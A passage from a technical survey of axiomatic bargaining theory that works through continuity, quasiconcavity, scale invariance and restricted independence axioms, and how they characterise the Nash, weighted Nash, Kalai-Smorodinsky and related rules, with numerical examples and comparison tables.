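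This argument relies on non-convexity, because on convex sets the selection can move continuously along the frontier between the two corners, as it does under the Nash rule. The argument does not use Arrow's axiom or anonymity.

Nishimura and Ok (2014), in *Non-existence of continuous choice functions*, prove a related result that doesn't need efficiency. No continuous single-valued rule can choose from every finite subset of a space with at least two dimensions if the space is compact or any two of its points are joined by a path. In a plane, for example, suppose two points rotate around each other until they have swapped places. A continuous rule would keep choosing the same point as it moved, so it would end up making a different choice from the pair it started with. Nishimura and Ok conclude that a theory of revealed preference for such spaces has to give up continuity or allow multi-valued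 choice.

On comprehensive sets, weakening efficiency also avoids the problem. The egalitarian rule is continuous and selects (4, 4) throughout the example with two peaks. Mariotti shows that any discontinuous single-valued rule that is weakly efficient and chooses rationally violates anonymity.

But the egalitarian rule can't be rationalised by a welfare function that rises whenever everybody gains. It can be rationalised by a continuous function, such as the smallest utility minus the total amount by which other people's utilities exceed it. This function gives (4, 8) a value of 0 and (1, 1) a value of 1, although both people have more in (4, 8). For each t, any function that rationalises the rule must give (t, t) a higher value than (t, t + 4), because the rule selects only (t, t) from the hull of (t, t + 4). If the function also rose whenever everybody gained, the intervals between these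 two values for different t could not overlap, and we would have the same contradiction as for leximin.

### Ok and Zhou's theorem

Ok and Zhou prove that a multi-valued rule on compact comprehensive sets maximises a continuous, strictly increasing and quasiconcave function if and only if it satisfies strong efficiency, Arrow's axiom, upper hemicontinuity and a weak compromise condition. The function need not be strictly quasiconcave, so a mixture of two vectors may have the same value as the worse of the two, but never a lower one.

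Nakamura's compromise condition has a similar motivation, but he applies it only to feasible sets where everybody has the same individual maximum. If a rule selects x and y, and a mixture of them is feasible, the rule must also select the mixture or some vector that gives nobody less than the mixture does. In the following table, this condition applies to all feasible sets, and each row shows a rule that violates one condition and satisfies the other three.

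| Condition | What it contributes | Rule that violates only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's axiom | a complete and transitive ordering | relative utilitarian |
| Strong efficiency | a strictly increasing function | maximin |
| Continuity | a continuous function | leximin |
| Compromise | a quasiconcave function | largest sum of squared utilities |

Maximin still has a continuous welfare function, the smallest utility, but this function gives (4, 4) and (4, 8) the same value. Nakada and Nakamura modify Ok and Zhou's theorem to cover such rules. They use their weaker efficiency condition, omit compromise, and obtain a continuous ordering that ranks a vector higher whenever everyone's utility rises.

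A rule that maximises the sum of squares violates the compromise condition. The sum is 50 for (1, 7) and (7, 1) but only 32 for their midpoint, (4, 4), so from the comprehensive hull of the three vectors, the rule selects the two unequal ones and rejects the midpoint.

The general argument is much the same. Suppose x and y are equally good and a mixture m of them is worse. From the hull of x, y and m, the rule selects x and y but not m. But the compromise condition requires it to select some vector that gives nobody less than m, and the only such vector in the hull is m, a contradiction. If x is better than y, continuity lets us move from x towards m until we reach a vector as good as y, and the same argument applies.

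I don't think quasiconcavity is undermined by cases where a compromise helps nobody, as when two patients each need a full dose of a medicine and there is only one dose. If half a dose does nothing, splitting it gives both patients utilities near zero, which is not the midpoint of the utility vectors from giving the whole dose to one patient or the other.

### Quasiconcavity and inequality

If the rule is anonymous, (4, 8) and (8, 4) are equally good, so quasiconcavity makes every mixture of them at least as good as either. One such mixture is (5, 7), which is also the result of starting at (4, 8) and transferring one unit of utility from person 2 to person 1. More generally, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers welfare if it narrows the gap between them and keeps their total utility the same. This is the *Pigou-Dalton principle*.

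The principle doesn't determine how much total utility an arbitrator should give up for equality. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* describes a family of welfare functions that range from no concern for equality towards leximin. We can compare them by the equal distribution that each ranks as equally good as (4, 8).

| Welfare function | Equal utility exactly as good as (4, 8) |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 6 |
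| √x₁ + √x₂ | 5.83 |
| log x₁ + log x₂ (the Nash ordering) | 5.66 |
| −1/x₁ − 1/x₂ | 5.33 |
| −1/x₁¹⁰ − 1/x₂¹⁰ | 4.29 |

If the power in the last row grows without limit, the value approaches 4 and the ordering approaches leximin. For example, −1/x₁ − 1/x₂ ranks (2, 100) above (3, 3), but squaring the denominators reverses the ranking, as leximin requires. A high enough power gives the leximin ranking for any two given vectors, but no single power does so for every pair. Even the tenth power ranks (1, 100) above (1.01, 1.01).

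*The Choquet Bargaining Solutions* (Ok and Zhou, 1997) characterises rules whose welfare functions are linear as long as the order of people from worst-off to best-off stays the same. One example gives the worse-off of two people a weight of 2/3 and the better-off a weight of 1/3, so (4, 8) is as good as about 5.33 for each person. This function is quasiconcave because the larger weight goes to the smaller utility.

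Without anonymity, quasiconcavity need not favour equal utilities. The weighted Nash rule with weights 3/4 and 1/4 maximises a quasiconcave function, but it ranks (9, 3) above (6, 6), with values of about 6.84 and 6. Moving three units from person 1 to person 2 therefore lowers welfare, even though it makes their utilities equal. Quasiconcavity only requires (6, 6), the midpoint of (9, 3) and (3, 9), to be at least as good as the worse of the two, which under this rule is (3, 9).

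## Testing scale invariance and finding the rules that satisfy it

Most welfare functions depend on the units in which we measure utility. If we measure person 1's utility in units a third as large, all of person 1's numbers triple, and a sum of utilities then gives that person three times as much weight. *Scale invariance* rules out such effects. Write a ∗ x for the vector (a₁x₁, …, aₙxₙ), where every aᵢ is positive, and a ∗ S for the set that results from rescaling every vector in S in this way. The axiom is:

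F(a ∗ S) = a ∗ F(S) for every feasible set S and every positive vector a.

The rule must select the rescaled versions of the vectors it selected before, and nothing else.

### Rescaling A

A is the comprehensive hull of (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1). Tripling person 1's utilities moves the corners to (12, 8), (18, 6) and (36, 1). Doubling person 2's utilities instead moves them to (4, 16), (6, 12) and (12, 2).

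| Rule | Selection from A | Person 1's utilities tripled | Person 2's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 6) | (18, 6) | (6, 12) |
| Utilitarian | (12, 1) | (36, 1) | (4, 16) |
| Maximin | (6, 6) | (8, 8) to (12, 8) | (6, 6) to (6, 12) |
| Relative utilitarian | (4, 8) | (12, 8) | (4, 16) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6, 4) | (18, 4) | (6, 8) |

The utilitarian rule passes the first test but fails the second, because when we double person 2's utilities, it switches from (12, 1) to the image of (4, 8). Maximin fails both tests. After the first rescaling, it no longer selects the image of (6, 6) and instead selects vectors that include the image of (4, 8). After the second, it adds vectors that it did not select before.

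The other three rules pass here, and their formulas show that they always will. Rescaling multiplies every product of utilities by the same number, a₁ × … × aₙ, so the Nash rule's comparisons do not change. The same is true of the weighted Nash rules. The relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules use normalised utilities, which stay the same because rescaling multiplies a person's utilities and their maximum by the same number. But these two rules violate Arrow's axiom, so the Nash rule is the only one in the table that passes both tests.

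### Weaker and stronger versions of the axiom

A weaker axiom allows only a common rescaling, in which we multiply everybody's utilities by the same number. This is appropriate if people's utilities have a common unit but the unit is arbitrary, as when we can count everyone's gains in dollars or cents. The utilitarian, maximin, egalitarian and leximin rules all satisfy this axiom. A planner who adds up utilities and gives a bonus of 1 when everybody has at least 1 violates it. From the hull of (3, 2.5) and (0.99, 5), this planner selects (3, 2.5). If we double all the utilities, both corners earn the bonus and the planner selects (1.98, 10).

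Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, allows a separate factor for each person but applies the axiom only to convex sets. Xu and Yoshihara consider this faithful to Nash's original, lottery-based idea of utility.

A much stronger axiom would let us replace each person's utilities by any increasing function of them, so that only the order of the numbers matters. The economist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no single-valued rule for two people can satisfy this axiom if both must gain from the agreement. In the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, we can replace x₁ by x₁² and x₂ by 2x₂ − x₂², both of which increase from 0 to 1. A point (t, 1 − t) on the frontier moves to (t², 1 − t²), which is also on the frontier, so the triangle does not change and the rule must select the same vector as before. But by the axiom, the selection must also move with the transformation,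 so the rule can select only a vector that the transformation leaves in place. These vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and at least one person gets nothing in each of them.

### From scale invariance to a weighted product

Suppose a rule satisfies Arrow's axiom, strong efficiency and scale invariance. For positive vectors, x ≽ y means that the rule selects x from the hull H(x, y). Rescaling this hull gives the hull of the rescaled vectors, so

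x ≽ y if and only if a ∗ x ≽ a ∗ y.

The ordering inherits the rule's scale invariance, so dividing each person's utilities by their utility in y doesn't change how x and y rank. Comparing x with y is therefore the same as comparing the vector of ratios xᵢ/yᵢ with (1, …, 1). For example, moving from (4, 8) to (6, 6) raises person 1's utility by half and lowers person 2's by a quarter. If this is an improvement, so is moving from (40, 4) to (60, 3), which changes their utilities by the same proportions.

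Logarithms turn these ratios into differences, so rescaling a vector adds a fixed amount to each person's log-utility. Let D be the collection of changes in log-utilities that leave the group at least as well off. By scale invariance, D is the same whichever vector we start from. We can now work out its shape:

1. If d and e are in D, so is d + e, because we can make one change after the other.
2. If d is in D, so is d/m for every whole number m. Otherwise d/m would make things worse, and repeating it m times, which adds up to d, would make things worse too.
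3. If the ordering is continuous, D also contains its limits. It therefore contains every positive multiple of its members and every mixture of them, so it is convex.
4. The ordering is complete, so for every change d, either d or its reversal −d is in D. A closed convex collection with this property is either the whole space or everything on one side of a flat surface through zero. It can't be the whole space, because lowering everybody's utility makes things worse.

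One side of a flat surface consists of the changes for which w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ ≥ 0, for some fixed weights. No weight can be negative, because raising everybody's utility is always an improvement. Strong efficiency also rules out a weight of zero, since the rule would then be indifferent to that person's gains. The ordering therefore ranks vectors by

w₁ log x₁ + … + wₙ log xₙ,

which is the logarithm of the product of the powers xᵢ^wᵢ. So the rule is a weighted Nash rule.

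Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, characterise all the continuous orderings of this kind. On positive vectors, if a scale-invariant ordering always counts a gain to one person at nobody's expense as an improvement, it must be representable by such a product, known as a Cobb-Douglas function. If only a gain to everybody has to count as an improvement, some weights may be zero. Nakada and Nakamura also take logarithms, and use a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to obtain the weights.

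With two people, one question is enough to find the weights. We ask the arbitrator by what factor person 2's utility would have to rise to make up for halving person 1's. Scale invariance makes the answer the same from every starting point. If the factor is 8, then (4, 8) is as good as (8, 1). Since 8 is 2³, person 1's weight is three times person 2's, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

The result leaves little room for different attitudes to inequality. Without scale invariance, an impartial arbitrator could treat (4, 8) as equivalent to 6 for each person, to 5.33, or to something close to 4. Scale invariance requires the arbitrator to treat it as equivalent to √32, or about 5.66, for each person. The weights in a weighted Nash rule can favour one person over another, but they can't be used to give equality more or less importance in general.

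### Why anonymity can replace continuity

For an anonymous rule, we don't need to assume continuity. We first show that swapping people's utilities in a positive vector x produces an equally good vector. Strong efficiency implies that the rule selects at least one corner of the hull of all the vectors we can make from x by such swaps, and anonymity implies that it selects them all. By Arrow's axiom, the rule therefore also selects any two of these corners from their own hull.

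Now suppose that (2, 1/2) is better than (1, 1). Then (1/2, 2) is also better than (1, 1). If we multiply person 1's utilities by 2 and person 2's by 1/2 in this second comparison, we find that (1, 1) is better than (2, 1/2), which contradicts our assumption. Supposing that (2, 1/2) is worse leads to the same kind of contradiction, so the two vectors must be tied.

For any number n of people, let d be a vector of log-utilities that sum to zero, and suppose d is better than the zero vector. Every permutation of d is then better than zero too. Improvements add up, so the sum of all n! permutations is also better than zero. But each person's entry in this sum is (n − 1)! times the sum of the entries of d, which is zero, so the zero vector would be better than itself, which is impossible. By the same argument, d can't be worse than zero, so it is tied with zero. Any two vectors with the same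 product of utilities are therefore tied. If x has a larger product than y, we can raise everybody's utility in y until the products match. The improved vector is tied with x and better than y, so x is better than y. The rule is therefore the Nash rule.

Xu and Yoshihara proved this theorem in 2006 by a different method. They chose units that turn two vectors with equal products into permutations of each other. For (3, 12) and (9, 4), we multiply person 2's utilities by 3/4 to get (3, 9) and (9, 3). An anonymous, strongly efficient rule must select both from their hull, so by scale invariance it must also select both original vectors from their hull. The method also works for larger groups. For example, halving the utilities of persons 2 and 3 turns (1, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 2) into (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1).

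Xu and Yoshihara show with examples that each of the theorem's four conditions is necessary. The rule that selects the whole feasible set violates only efficiency. The utilitarian rule violates only scale invariance, and the rule that selects every strongly efficient vector violates only Arrow's axiom. Squaring person 1's utility before multiplying gives a rule that violates only anonymity.

### Ways of breaking ties

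A rule that is neither anonymous nor continuous need not be a weighted Nash rule. One example is the rule that maximises the product of two people's utilities and breaks ties in favour of person 1. Rescaling preserves both the ties and the order of person 1's utilities, so the rule is scale invariant. It also maximises an ordering, so it satisfies Arrow's axiom, but breaking the ties makes it discontinuous. The third step of the logarithmic argument fails for this rule because D contains only half of its boundary line.

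Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe all the single-valued rules of this kind on certain domains that include non-convex sets. Each rule has an ordered list of sets of weights. It maximises the weighted product of utilities using the first set, breaks ties with the second, and continues until one utility vector is left. Suppose the first weights are equal, the second give all the weight to person 1, and the third give it all to person 2. If (2, 2, 2), (4, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1) tie for the highest product, 8, the second step eliminates (2, 2, 2) and the third selects (4, 2, 1).

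The list of weights comes from the geometry of log-utilities. If a single-valued rule never treats two positive vectors as tied, every nonzero change in log-utilities is either an improvement or a deterioration. Qin and colleagues show that the improvements form a convex set and that the deteriorations are its mirror image. The boundary between them is a flat surface through zero, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the first set of weights. The surface also contains improvements and deteriorations, and the flat boundary between these, which has one dimension fewer, gives the second set in the same way. This repeats until only zero is left.

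### Zero and negative utilities

Rescaling cannot turn a zero into a positive number, so the logarithmic argument does not cover vectors that give somebody nothing. For choice rules, Arrow's axiom closes this gap. Suppose an anonymous rule satisfies the other conditions. The vector (1/5, 5) has a product of 1, so it is tied with (1, 1), and the rule selects both from their hull. This hull contains H((1, 1), (0, 5)), so by Arrow's axiom the rule selects only (1, 1) from the smaller hull. It therefore can't select (0, 5) from any feasible set that contains (1, 1). The same argument works for a weighted Nash rule with positive weights.

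Xu and Yoshihara point out that the rule that maximises person 1's utility and breaks ties by person 2's is single-valued, strongly efficient and scale invariant, and has a rationalising ordering. Yet it selects (5, 0) when (1, 1) is available, and no weighted Nash rule with positive weights makes the same selections.

For orderings, zeros cause a different problem. Weymark and Tsui show that once vectors with zeros are included, no continuous, scale-invariant ordering always ranks a vector higher when one person gains and nobody loses. With equal weights, for example, (1/k, 2) and (2/k, 1) are tied for every k because they have the same product. As k grows, they approach (0, 2) and (0, 1), so by continuity these must also be tied, even though person 2 has more in the first and person 1 has zero in both. This conflict doesn't affect the Nash rule, which never selects either vector from a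 feasible set.

Scale invariance is more restrictive when some people can end up worse off than under disagreement, because utilities can then be negative. Weymark and Tsui prove that if a continuous, scale-invariant ordering of all utility vectors ranks one vector above another whenever everyone is better off, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's utility determines every comparison. Nebel (2023) gives a shorter proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*.

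Rescaling can turn any vector in which person 1 gains and person 2 loses into any other such vector, and it leaves the disagreement point (0, 0) unchanged. So (1000, −0.001) and (0.001, −1000) must both be better than disagreement or both be worse. They can't be tied with it, because then all such vectors would be equally good, even when one is better than another for both people. The same applies to the vectors in which person 2 gains and person 1 loses.

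The two kinds of vector can't both be worse than disagreement. If they were, any vector in which one person loses and the other stays at zero would also be worse, since we can improve it for both people and still have a vector worse than disagreement. By continuity, (0, −1) would then be worse than (−δ, 0) for some small δ, and (−δ, 0) would be worse than (0, −ε) for some small ε. But multiplying person 2's utilities by ε in the first comparison makes (0, −ε) worse than (−δ, 0), which contradicts the second. A similar argument shows that the two kinds can't both be better than disagreement. So when the two people's interests conflict, the same person always determines whether a vector is better than disagreement, and the rest of the proof extends this to all other comparisons.

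Bargaining theory avoids this result by assuming that nobody has to accept less than they would get if the parties failed to agree. A planner who can impose losses cannot rely on that assumption. Nebel suggests that the theorem provides the best case for thinking that an ethically defensible continuous ordering of all utility vectors requires comparisons between people, but adds that this argument involves considerable subtleties.

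### Nash's proof on convex sets

We can obtain the Nash rule on convex sets without constructing an ordering. Nash considered single-valued rules for two people, but *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality* (Nakamura, 2023) gives a version of the uniqueness argument for any number of people. The conditions are weak efficiency, Nash's symmetry condition, scale invariance and Nash's independence condition.

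1. Let S be a convex feasible set, and choose units so that the vector with the largest product becomes (1, …, 1).
2. Every vector in the rescaled set then has a sum of at most n. If some vector z had a larger sum, we could move a small part of the way from (1, …, 1) towards z. Convexity makes the new vector feasible, and for a small enough step its product would be greater than 1.
3. The rescaled set therefore lies inside the set T of all non-negative vectors whose sum is at most n. T is symmetric, so the rule selects (1, …, 1) from it.
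4. This vector is also in the rescaled set, so by Nash's condition the rule selects it there too. Changing back to the original units gives the vector in S with the largest product.

For example, removing every vector that gives person 1 more than 6 from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 8) leaves a set in which the product of the two utilities is largest at (6, 4). Dividing person 1's utilities by 6 and person 2's by 4 turns this vector into (1, 1) and places the set inside the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The rule must select (1, 1) from this triangle, so it selects (6, 4) from the set before rescaling.

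The proof also works without symmetry. Suppose that, from the set of vectors whose entries sum to at most 1, a rule selects a positive vector w whose entries sum to exactly 1. We can use w as the weights, rescale any convex set so that its best vector under the weighted product becomes w, and repeat the argument. An arbitrator who divides one unit of utility into 3/4 and 1/4 must therefore use these weights on every convex set. Qin, Tan and Wong show more generally that choices from simple problems reveal all of a rule's weights.

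Scale invariance and Nash's condition together nearly imply efficiency. Suppose a rule selects (3, 2) from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 8), although (6, 4) is feasible. If we halve everybody's utilities, the smaller triangle still contains (3, 2), so Nash's condition requires the rule to select it again. But scale invariance requires (1.5, 1). An inefficient selection can avoid this conflict only if it gives someone zero utility.

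Alvin Roth showed in 1977 that we can replace weak efficiency with the condition that everybody gains from the agreement. Anbarci and Sun (2011), in *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution*, use a condition weaker than either. Nakamura requires only that somebody gains in at least one problem, but adds continuity. These results do not carry over to multi-valued rules. For example, the rule that selects every vector giving everybody something satisfies Arrow's axiom, anonymity and scale invariance, but is inefficient.

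Nash's proof fails on A. If we divide both people's utilities by 6, (6, 6) becomes (1, 1), but (12, 1) becomes (2, 1/6), whose sum is more than 2, so the rescaled set doesn't fit inside the triangle. Some non-convex sets still have a single best vector for each choice of weights. One is the set where √x₁ + √x₂ ≤ 1, whose frontier curves inwards but becomes strictly convex when we take logarithms. The product of utilities is largest at (1/4, 1/4). Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, show that, under some regularity conditions, a property they call log-convexity is necessary and sufficient for Nash's axioms to determine a unique single-valued rule once we fix the weights.

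### How the theorems for non-convex sets differ

Kaneko's *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem* (1980) allowed non-convex sets and multi-valued rules, and showed that the extended bargaining model is formally equivalent to maximising the Nash welfare function. The survey states Kaneko's theorem using continuity, strong efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and Arrow's axiom, but Xu and Yoshihara's 2006 theorem shows that continuity is redundant.

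Their 2013 article replaces Arrow's axiom with binary contraction and binary expansion. With strong efficiency, scale invariance and anonymity, these conditions again give the Nash rule. Weak efficiency, which the survey uses when stating this result, is not enough because the rule that selects every weakly efficient vector would also satisfy the conditions. Without anonymity, the article obtains the weighted Nash rules by adding strict individual rationality and a form of continuity that applies only to hulls of two vectors.

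Zhou's theorem concerns single-valued rules that satisfy Nash's condition, strict individual rationality, and scale invariance only on convex sets. Such a rule always selects a vector that some weighted Nash rule also selects. Scale invariance on convex sets is enough because chains of choices from these sets already rank any two positive vectors with different weighted products. In each step, Nash's condition implies that the rule makes the same choice from the comprehensive hull of the two vectors as from the convex set, and transitivity connects the steps. The chains do not rank vectors with equal weighted products, so the theorem does not determine how the rule breaks ties.

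In 2012 Peters and Vermeulen published a more general result for multi-valued rules that satisfy weak efficiency, scale invariance and Arrow's axiom. Every such rule selects from the outcomes chosen by some weighted Nash rule, some of whose weights may be zero.

| Theorem | Type of rule | Conditions besides scale invariance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko, 1980 | multi-valued | strong efficiency, anonymity, Arrow's axiom, continuity | the Nash rule |
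| Zhou, 1997 | single-valued | strict individual rationality, Nash's condition | selects from a weighted Nash rule |
| Xu and Yoshihara, 2006 | multi-valued | strong efficiency, anonymity, Arrow's axiom | the Nash rule |
| Xu and Yoshihara, 2013 | multi-valued | strong efficiency, strict individual rationality, binary conditions, continuity on pairs | the weighted Nash rules |
| Peters and Vermeulen, 2012 | multi-valued | weak efficiency, Arrow's axiom | selects from a weighted Nash rule |

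Xu and Yoshihara's survey states the last result as an "if and only if", which is too strong. Their equitable Nash rule selects only vectors that the Nash rule selects, but it violates Arrow's axiom. Selecting only vectors that a weighted Nash rule selects is necessary but not sufficient, because a rule must also break ties consistently.

An earlier working paper on the same problem, *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions*, describes the additional requirement as a specific decomposition of the curves on which the weighted product is constant. Each vector on the curve through (1, …, 1) is better than, tied with or worse than (1, …, 1), and by scale invariance this division determines how the rule handles every other tie in the weighted product. For two people, positive weights and strongly efficient rules on all compact comprehensive sets, only three methods are consistent: keep every tie,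 always favour person 1 or always favour person 2. The equitable Nash rule instead favours whichever tied vector is more balanced relative to the individual maxima, which vary from set to set.

If a rule only has to choose from finite sets, stranger rules are possible. The working paper constructs some using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. The axiom can guarantee that an object exists without giving a way to specify it, so no arbitrator could follow such a rule in practice.

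### Should units and intensities matter?

Nash justified scale invariance on the grounds that utility units are arbitrary. If we triple all of person 1's numbers and change nothing else, we have only described the same negotiation differently, so the group should make the same agreement. This is convincing when we have no way to compare one person's units with another's, but arbitrary units alone do not rule out the utilitarian rule. A planner can add one person's gains in dollars to another's in euros by using an exchange rate, and can adjust the rate if either unit changes. To rule out the utilitarian rule, we must also assume that there is no exchange rate for utility. Nebel notes that several philosophers and economists have questioned the general inference from how we measure utilities to what an ordering must ignore.

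The survey by Xu and Yoshihara gives a second interpretation of scale invariance, called independence of utility intensities. Person 1's utilities may triple because person 1 really does come to enjoy everything three times as much. A utilitarian would then give more weight to person 1's share, while maximin would shift the settlement towards person 2. Under scale invariance, stronger feelings neither increase nor reduce a person's influence. This justification does not depend on lotteries, so it also applies to non-convex sets.

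A third justification is based on responsibility. If person 1 develops a skill that triples their utility from every agreement, the Nash outcome changes from (6, 6) to (18, 6). Person 1 keeps the whole benefit and person 2 is unaffected. This seems fair if people are responsible for what they can achieve, but less so if the change is due to luck.

Suppose that an illness divides person 1's utilities in A by 100, and that a planner can compare the two people's utilities. The options are now (0.04, 8), (0.06, 6) and (0.12, 1). The Nash rule selects (0.06, 6), which gives person 1 only 0.02 more than (0.04, 8) and gives person 2 two units less. A utilitarian planner would select (0.04, 8) because person 1 would gain so little from person 2's loss. A planner who gives priority to the worst-off would think that (0.06, 6) does too little for person 1, and would include (0.12, 1) in the selection.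 Both planners treat the illness as relevant, but a scale-invariant rule must give the same result as if we had only changed person 1's units.

Concern about poverty raises the same difficulty. A poverty line is a fixed level of utility, and rescaling can move a person across it. A planner who gives special weight to people below the line therefore has to reject scale invariance, even if their choices satisfy Arrow's axiom. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, re-examines scale invariance considering both poverty and relative inequality.

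## Restricting Arrow's axiom to problems with equal individual maxima

With scale invariance, Arrow's axiom leaves little besides the Nash rule and its weighted versions. The relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are also scale invariant, but both violate Arrow's axiom when we shrink A to B by removing (12, 1). Removing that point lowers person 1's individual maximum from 12 to 6, which critics of Nash's condition see as a good reason for the settlement to change. We can meet their objection by requiring consistency only when a contraction leaves the individual maxima unchanged or changes them all in the same proportion. A rule that satisfies this weaker axiom may not maximise any ordering of utility vectors, but if it is also scale invariant, it maximises an ordering of *normalised* utilities.

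### Three ways to restrict the axiom

In *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem*, Roth (1977) applied Nash's condition only to pairs of sets with the same individual maxima. In *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, Kıbrıs (2004) traces this proposal to the criticism that Nash's condition makes a rule not sensitive enough to changes in the feasible set.

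Kıbrıs also points out that Roth's condition never compares a set with a rescaled version of itself, because rescaling changes the maxima. It therefore avoids the conflict between Nash's condition and scale invariance that arises for inefficient rules. For example, with two people and convex sets, the rule that gives each person a quarter of their maximum is scale invariant and violates Nash's condition, but it satisfies Roth's because it depends only on the maxima.

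Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, used a stronger condition, which also applies when a contraction multiplies everybody's maximum by the same number. Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, reports the argument that such a contraction preserves people's relative bargaining power, so they should agree on the same outcome if it is still available. The rule that gives everyone a quarter of their maximum violates Dubra's condition.

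These conditions are for single-valued rules. Xu and Yoshihara extend Roth's condition to multi-valued rules by applying Arrow's axiom only when each person's maximum is the same in both sets. They considered a similar axiom in 2006. Nakamura instead applies Arrow's axiom when everybody has the same maximum within each set. That common maximum can differ between the sets, for example 5 in the larger set and 4 in the smaller one.

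The table shows which conditions apply to four contractions, described by the individual maxima before and after.

| Condition | (12, 8) to (6, 8) | (12, 8) to (12, 8) | (12, 8) to (6, 4) | (5, 5) to (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, Arrow | applies | applies | applies | applies |
| Roth, Xu and Yoshihara | silent | applies | silent | silent |
| Dubra | silent | applies | applies | applies |
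| Nakamura | silent | silent | silent | applies |

The first contraction is the step from A to B, so all three restrictions let the settlement change there.

Nakamura's condition applies to the fewest contractions, but for scale-invariant rules it extends to all those that Dubra's covers. If the maxima fall from (12, 8) to (6, 4), we can divide person 1's utilities in both sets by 12 and person 2's by 8. The maxima are then (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2), so Nakamura's condition applies to the rescaled sets. By scale invariance, the conclusion also holds for the original sets. The same method works for contractions that leave the maxima unchanged.

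### How far the restriction answers the critics

Dubra presents restricted independence as overcoming the major criticisms of Nash's condition. There is a good case for this on convex sets. Suppose a rule selects (5, 5) from the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, and a contraction keeps this vector and both individual maxima. Then (10, 0) and (0, 10) must still be feasible, and by convexity so is the rest of the triangle. Any contraction of this triangle that damages one person's position must therefore change a maximum.

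If problems need not be convex, we can remove every vector that gives person 1 more than 5 and person 2 more than nothing. Person 1's maximum is still 10 because (10, 0) remains, so all three restrictions require the rule to select (5, 5) again. But person 1 has lost every agreement that gave them more than 5 and gave person 2 any reason to accept. Thomson's question of why the compromise should not move against someone in this position applies just as much as before.

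Others may think that the restriction gives up too much. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recall that in 1951 Arrow called the method of putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adding them up "extremely unsatisfactory", because alternatives that are worse for everybody can affect the result. To avoid this, Gonczarowski and Segev set each person's scale by the range of that person's utilities on the efficient frontier.

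Dominated alternatives have no such effect on the rules considered here, because the bottom of each person's scale is fixed at disagreement and some strongly efficient vector always gives that person their maximum. But efficient vectors that nobody would select can still matter. For example, under the relative utilitarian rule, adding (12, 1) reverses the ranking of (4, 8) and (6, 6).

### Why Roth's condition does not single out a rule

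If we replace Nash's independence condition with Roth's, Nash's other axioms no longer determine a unique rule. The Nash rule satisfies Roth's condition because it is weaker than Nash's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also satisfies it, because the line from the origin to the ideal point doesn't move if the maxima stay the same. On convex sets for two people, both rules are also efficient, symmetric and scale invariant.

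*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) gives an example in which the two rules disagree. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. Each person's utility is proportional to the amount they receive, up to a maximum of 1. The Nash rule gives each of them half the serving, so Abe's utility is 0.75 and Bea's is 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Abe two fifths and Bea three fifths, so both have a utility of 0.6.

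We can justify the equal split by first imagining that Abe wants the whole serving. His maximum would be 1.5, and after a change of units the problem would be symmetric, so each person would get half. Under Nash's condition, the split should then stay the same when Abe's appetite is smaller, because it is still feasible. But this step lowers Abe's maximum from 1.5 to 1 and leaves Bea's at 1, so none of the restricted conditions applies. Nalebuff uses a limited condition similar to Roth's and notes that it does not generally give a unique solution. *A Class of Solution to Bargaining Problems* likewise combines a generalised independence condition with Nash's other three axioms and obtains a whole class of rules.

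Some theorems use *individual monotonicity* to narrow the choice of rule. For two people, this means that if the feasible set expands without changing one person's maximum, the other person does not lose. The Nash rule violates this condition. It selects (15, 15) from the convex set with corners (0, 0), (0, 20), (15, 15) and (20, 0). Replacing the corner (15, 15) with (20, 14) expands the set and leaves both maxima at 20, but the rule then selects (20, 14), so person 2 loses one unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each person about 15.4 in the larger set.

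Dubra's theorem combines individual monotonicity with strong efficiency, scale invariance and restricted independence. For two people and convex sets, these conditions give a one-parameter family of asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. Each rule starts from the disagreement point and raises the two people's normalised utilities in a fixed ratio until it reaches the frontier. If one person can still gain without the other losing, the rule includes that gain.

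Driesen also states Haruo Imai's theorem that, for any number of people, strong efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity, individual monotonicity and Roth's condition together give leximin applied to normalised utilities. Driesen drops anonymity and obtains weighted versions of this rule, using a condition that applies Dubra's reasoning to groups. The condition covers contractions that restrict only one group's utilities and reduce its members' maxima in the same proportion. If the selected vector is still feasible and people outside the group get the same as before, people inside it should too. Driesen also assumes that everybody gains from the agreement, so that each person's weight is positive.

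### Nakamura's two theorems

Nakamura asks what the other conditions imply without this kind of monotonicity. His feasible sets are compact and comprehensive but need not be convex. Each person must get something in at least one feasible vector, though not necessarily the same vector for everyone. His domain therefore includes the hull of (5, 0) and (0, 5), which Xu and Yoshihara exclude.

Write x/m(S) for the vector of normalised utilities (x₁/m₁(S), …, xₙ/mₙ(S)). An ordering ≽ rationalises a rule *after normalisation* if, for every feasible set S,

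F(S) = {x in S : x/m(S) ≽ y/m(S) for every y in S}.

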